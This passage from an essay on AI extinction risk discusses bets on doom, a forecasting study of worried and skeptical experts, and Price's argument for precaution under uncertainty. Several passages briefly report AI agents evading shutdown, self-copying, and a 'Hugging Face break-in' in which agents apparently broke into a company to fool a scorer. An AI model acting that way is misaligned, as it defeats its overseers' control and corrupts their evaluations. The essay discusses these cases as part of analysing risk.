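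A larger bet over a shorter period is a better test of sincerity. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes one made in 2024. A man who guessed that the risk of extinction was one in ten million a year paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In return, Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, agreed to pay him or an organization of his choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn is in effect paying interest of about 20% a year above inflation, a rate few people would accept just to borrow money. He may have agreed partly to get PauseAI the donation, but he evidently takes the danger seriously. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports making a smaller bet with Colbourn on the same terms as his bet with Yudkowsky.

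Such bets show a novice that the bettor means what he says and is fairly sure of it. They give her almost no evidence about whether he is right, because she will see for herself whether people are alive in 2030, and the payment adds nothing to that. If Yudkowsky had put the risk at 36%, just enough to make the bet worthwhile at a 2% return, humanity's survival would favor someone who put the risk near zero over him by only about 1.6 to 1.

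The parties to a bet can learn more from it if the winner can collect whichever way it turns out. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that it won't, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, so the two sides disagree about something that official statistics can settle. But a novice who wants to know about extinction also has to ask what such growth would imply about it.

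### Questions that both sides helped to choose

The Forecasting Research Institute put that sort of question to the people who disagree. Its 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people, mostly recommended by the effective altruism community or by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

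For eight weeks in 2023, the skeptics and the worried participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

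Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because by the end each side could summarize the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas for questions that might change people's minds, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The researchers turned the best ideas into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes, and the researchers calculated the implied probability of catastrophe if it was no. The table gives each group's medians for five questions. The researchers took each median separately, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent.

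| Question | Chance of yes (worried / skeptics) | Worried group's estimate of catastrophe (if yes / if no) | Skeptics' estimate of catastrophe (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
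| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030 | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in a year before 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.5% / 0.1% |

Learning the answer to the METR question, one of the best for bringing the groups together, would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

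Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. People who are nearly certain must expect future evidence to leave them nearly certain. They may be wrong about that, since a surprise can move them much further than they expected.

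Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would cut its estimate to 6% if the safety researchers halved theirs, but the skeptics wouldn't change their estimate in that case. The skeptics would raise theirs to 1% if superforecasters became alarmed. A novice relying on these questions would still have to choose whose opinion counts. The worried group also cared about whether someone would find a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI, but experts chosen by that group would decide whether anyone had. Both groups gave this a 5% chance, and the skeptics said it wouldn't affect their estimate.

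The study's most informative question for the worried group was whether annual growth would exceed 15%, but participants interpreted such growth differently. One worried participant said he would be less afraid if humanity survived such a year. A skeptic thought rapid growth might mean that AI's influence had outgrown people's control over it. Even after MacAskill or Moll wins the bet, their audience may disagree about what the result shows.

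By October 2026 no event had clearly settled any of the questions that mattered most to either group. Some can't be settled before 2030 because they ask what superforecasters will think then. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest to settling two others, including the METR question, but METR's investigators did not report all three abilities. Cotra predicted that agents would probably be capable of a rogue deployment within six months, which suggests she thought they weren't yet.

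The other question is whether developers will try to disable an expensive AI system after it shows "power-seeking behavior". OpenAI moved to contain its agents, but people disagree about whether agents that break into a company to fool a scorer are seeking power. AI has made rapid progress in mathematics since 2023, so the question about novel math problems may resolve early. If the answer is yes, the skeptics' estimate of the risk will rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's estimate will fall slightly.

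The study did better at showing what the two sides disagree about. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics, that AI would do something terrible to humanity within the next thousand years, such as halving the population. But the worried group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while worried participants thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

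A novice can't check either starting point, but she may not need to. One of the skeptics wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high".

### Acting without choosing an expert

Elizabeth Anderson advises a novice to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but the novice still has to choose what to do, and doing nothing is one of the choices. A doctor who can't tell whether a patient's chest pain is a heart attack doesn't send him home to wait for the cardiologists to agree.

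Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of emergency room doctors, who accept many false alarms in order to miss very few heart attacks. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go in order to convict few innocent ones. In both cases the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Price thinks that wrongly ignoring a danger to all of humanity is so much worse than wrongly heeding it that people who dismiss the danger need a far stronger case than people who take it seriously. He used to be academic director of a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, so he isn't a neutral party.

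His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather might make the seals fail. NASA officials were appalled by the engineers' advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management put the risk of a disaster at 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100.

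Price admits that the engineers' expertise was much clearer than anyone's expertise about future AI, because they had worked on the part they were worried about. The example also benefits from hindsight. If NASA had cancelled a launch that would have gone safely, few people would remember it, so famous cases of ignored warnings can't show how often warnings are right.

The principle doesn't depend on the example, though, and a short calculation shows how it can spare a novice from choosing between experts. Suppose a precaution would reduce the risk by a fraction *r*, and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The precaution is worthwhile if

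probability of catastrophe × r × 8 billion > cost of the precaution, in lives

If a precaution halves the risk and does as much harm as losing a million lives, it is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.025%. In the Institute's study, the skeptics' final estimate was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%, so both should support the precaution, and a novice can support it without knowing which group is right. But if it reduces the risk by only 1%, the threshold rises to 1.25%. The worried group should then support it and the skeptics should oppose it, so the novice has to choose between them.

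### Whether a low bar lets in every doomsayer

Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always claim that it will end the world. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks payment is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh his doubts.

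The same trick works on a novice who tries to be modest. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that a doomsayer knows what he is talking about, and he says there is a 10% chance that everyone will die. She should then put the risk at 0.1% or higher, which is more than enough to justify the precaution above. But if she also gives a 1% chance to a cult leader who dreamed the date of the apocalypse, the same reasoning will require her to obey him.

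Price replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Neither reply helps a novice on a cognitive island very much, because she can't tell who has the expertise and the cult leader can also claim a probability of 10%.

A better reply uses the estimates of people who have studied the warning and rejected it. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and still gave a 0.12% chance of catastrophe. Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude limit on the risk that people should accept from AI. The skeptics' estimate is about 12,000 times higher, though a chance per flight isn't really comparable to a chance per century. Even the man who bet €10,000 against doom guessed a risk of one in 10 million per year,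 which would be at Price's limit if that limit were per year.

The cult leader's critics give his dream no chance. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, physicists answered that higher-energy cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth for billions of years. Physics is subtle but not isolated, so a novice had good reason to accept that answer. Nobody has a comparable answer to fears of an AI catastrophe. A novice can also use the other lay tests to screen out frauds and people who never answer criticism.

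Screening will still leave more than one warning. If fifty pass and heeding each costs 1% of the world's income, heeding them all will cost half of it. Choosing among them means judging which dangers are likelier and which precautions work, and that again requires experts.

Precautions can also harm people. If restrictions delayed a medicine that would have saved a million people, those deaths would count against the restrictions. Some precautions might even increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI would. In that case the fraction *r* is negative, and no probability of catastrophe can justify the precaution. The low bar is therefore a much better argument for investigating a danger than for any particular way of reducing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions is compatible with the low bar, since a government can investigate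 a warning and still need stronger evidence before it limits what people may do.

Some precautions make sense almost regardless of who is right about extinction. Critics who blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's sloppiness and researchers who saw it as a step toward a takeover can both support keeping AI agents securely off the internet during testing. This is a small burden compared with halting AI development, and outsiders can see whether the agents get out.
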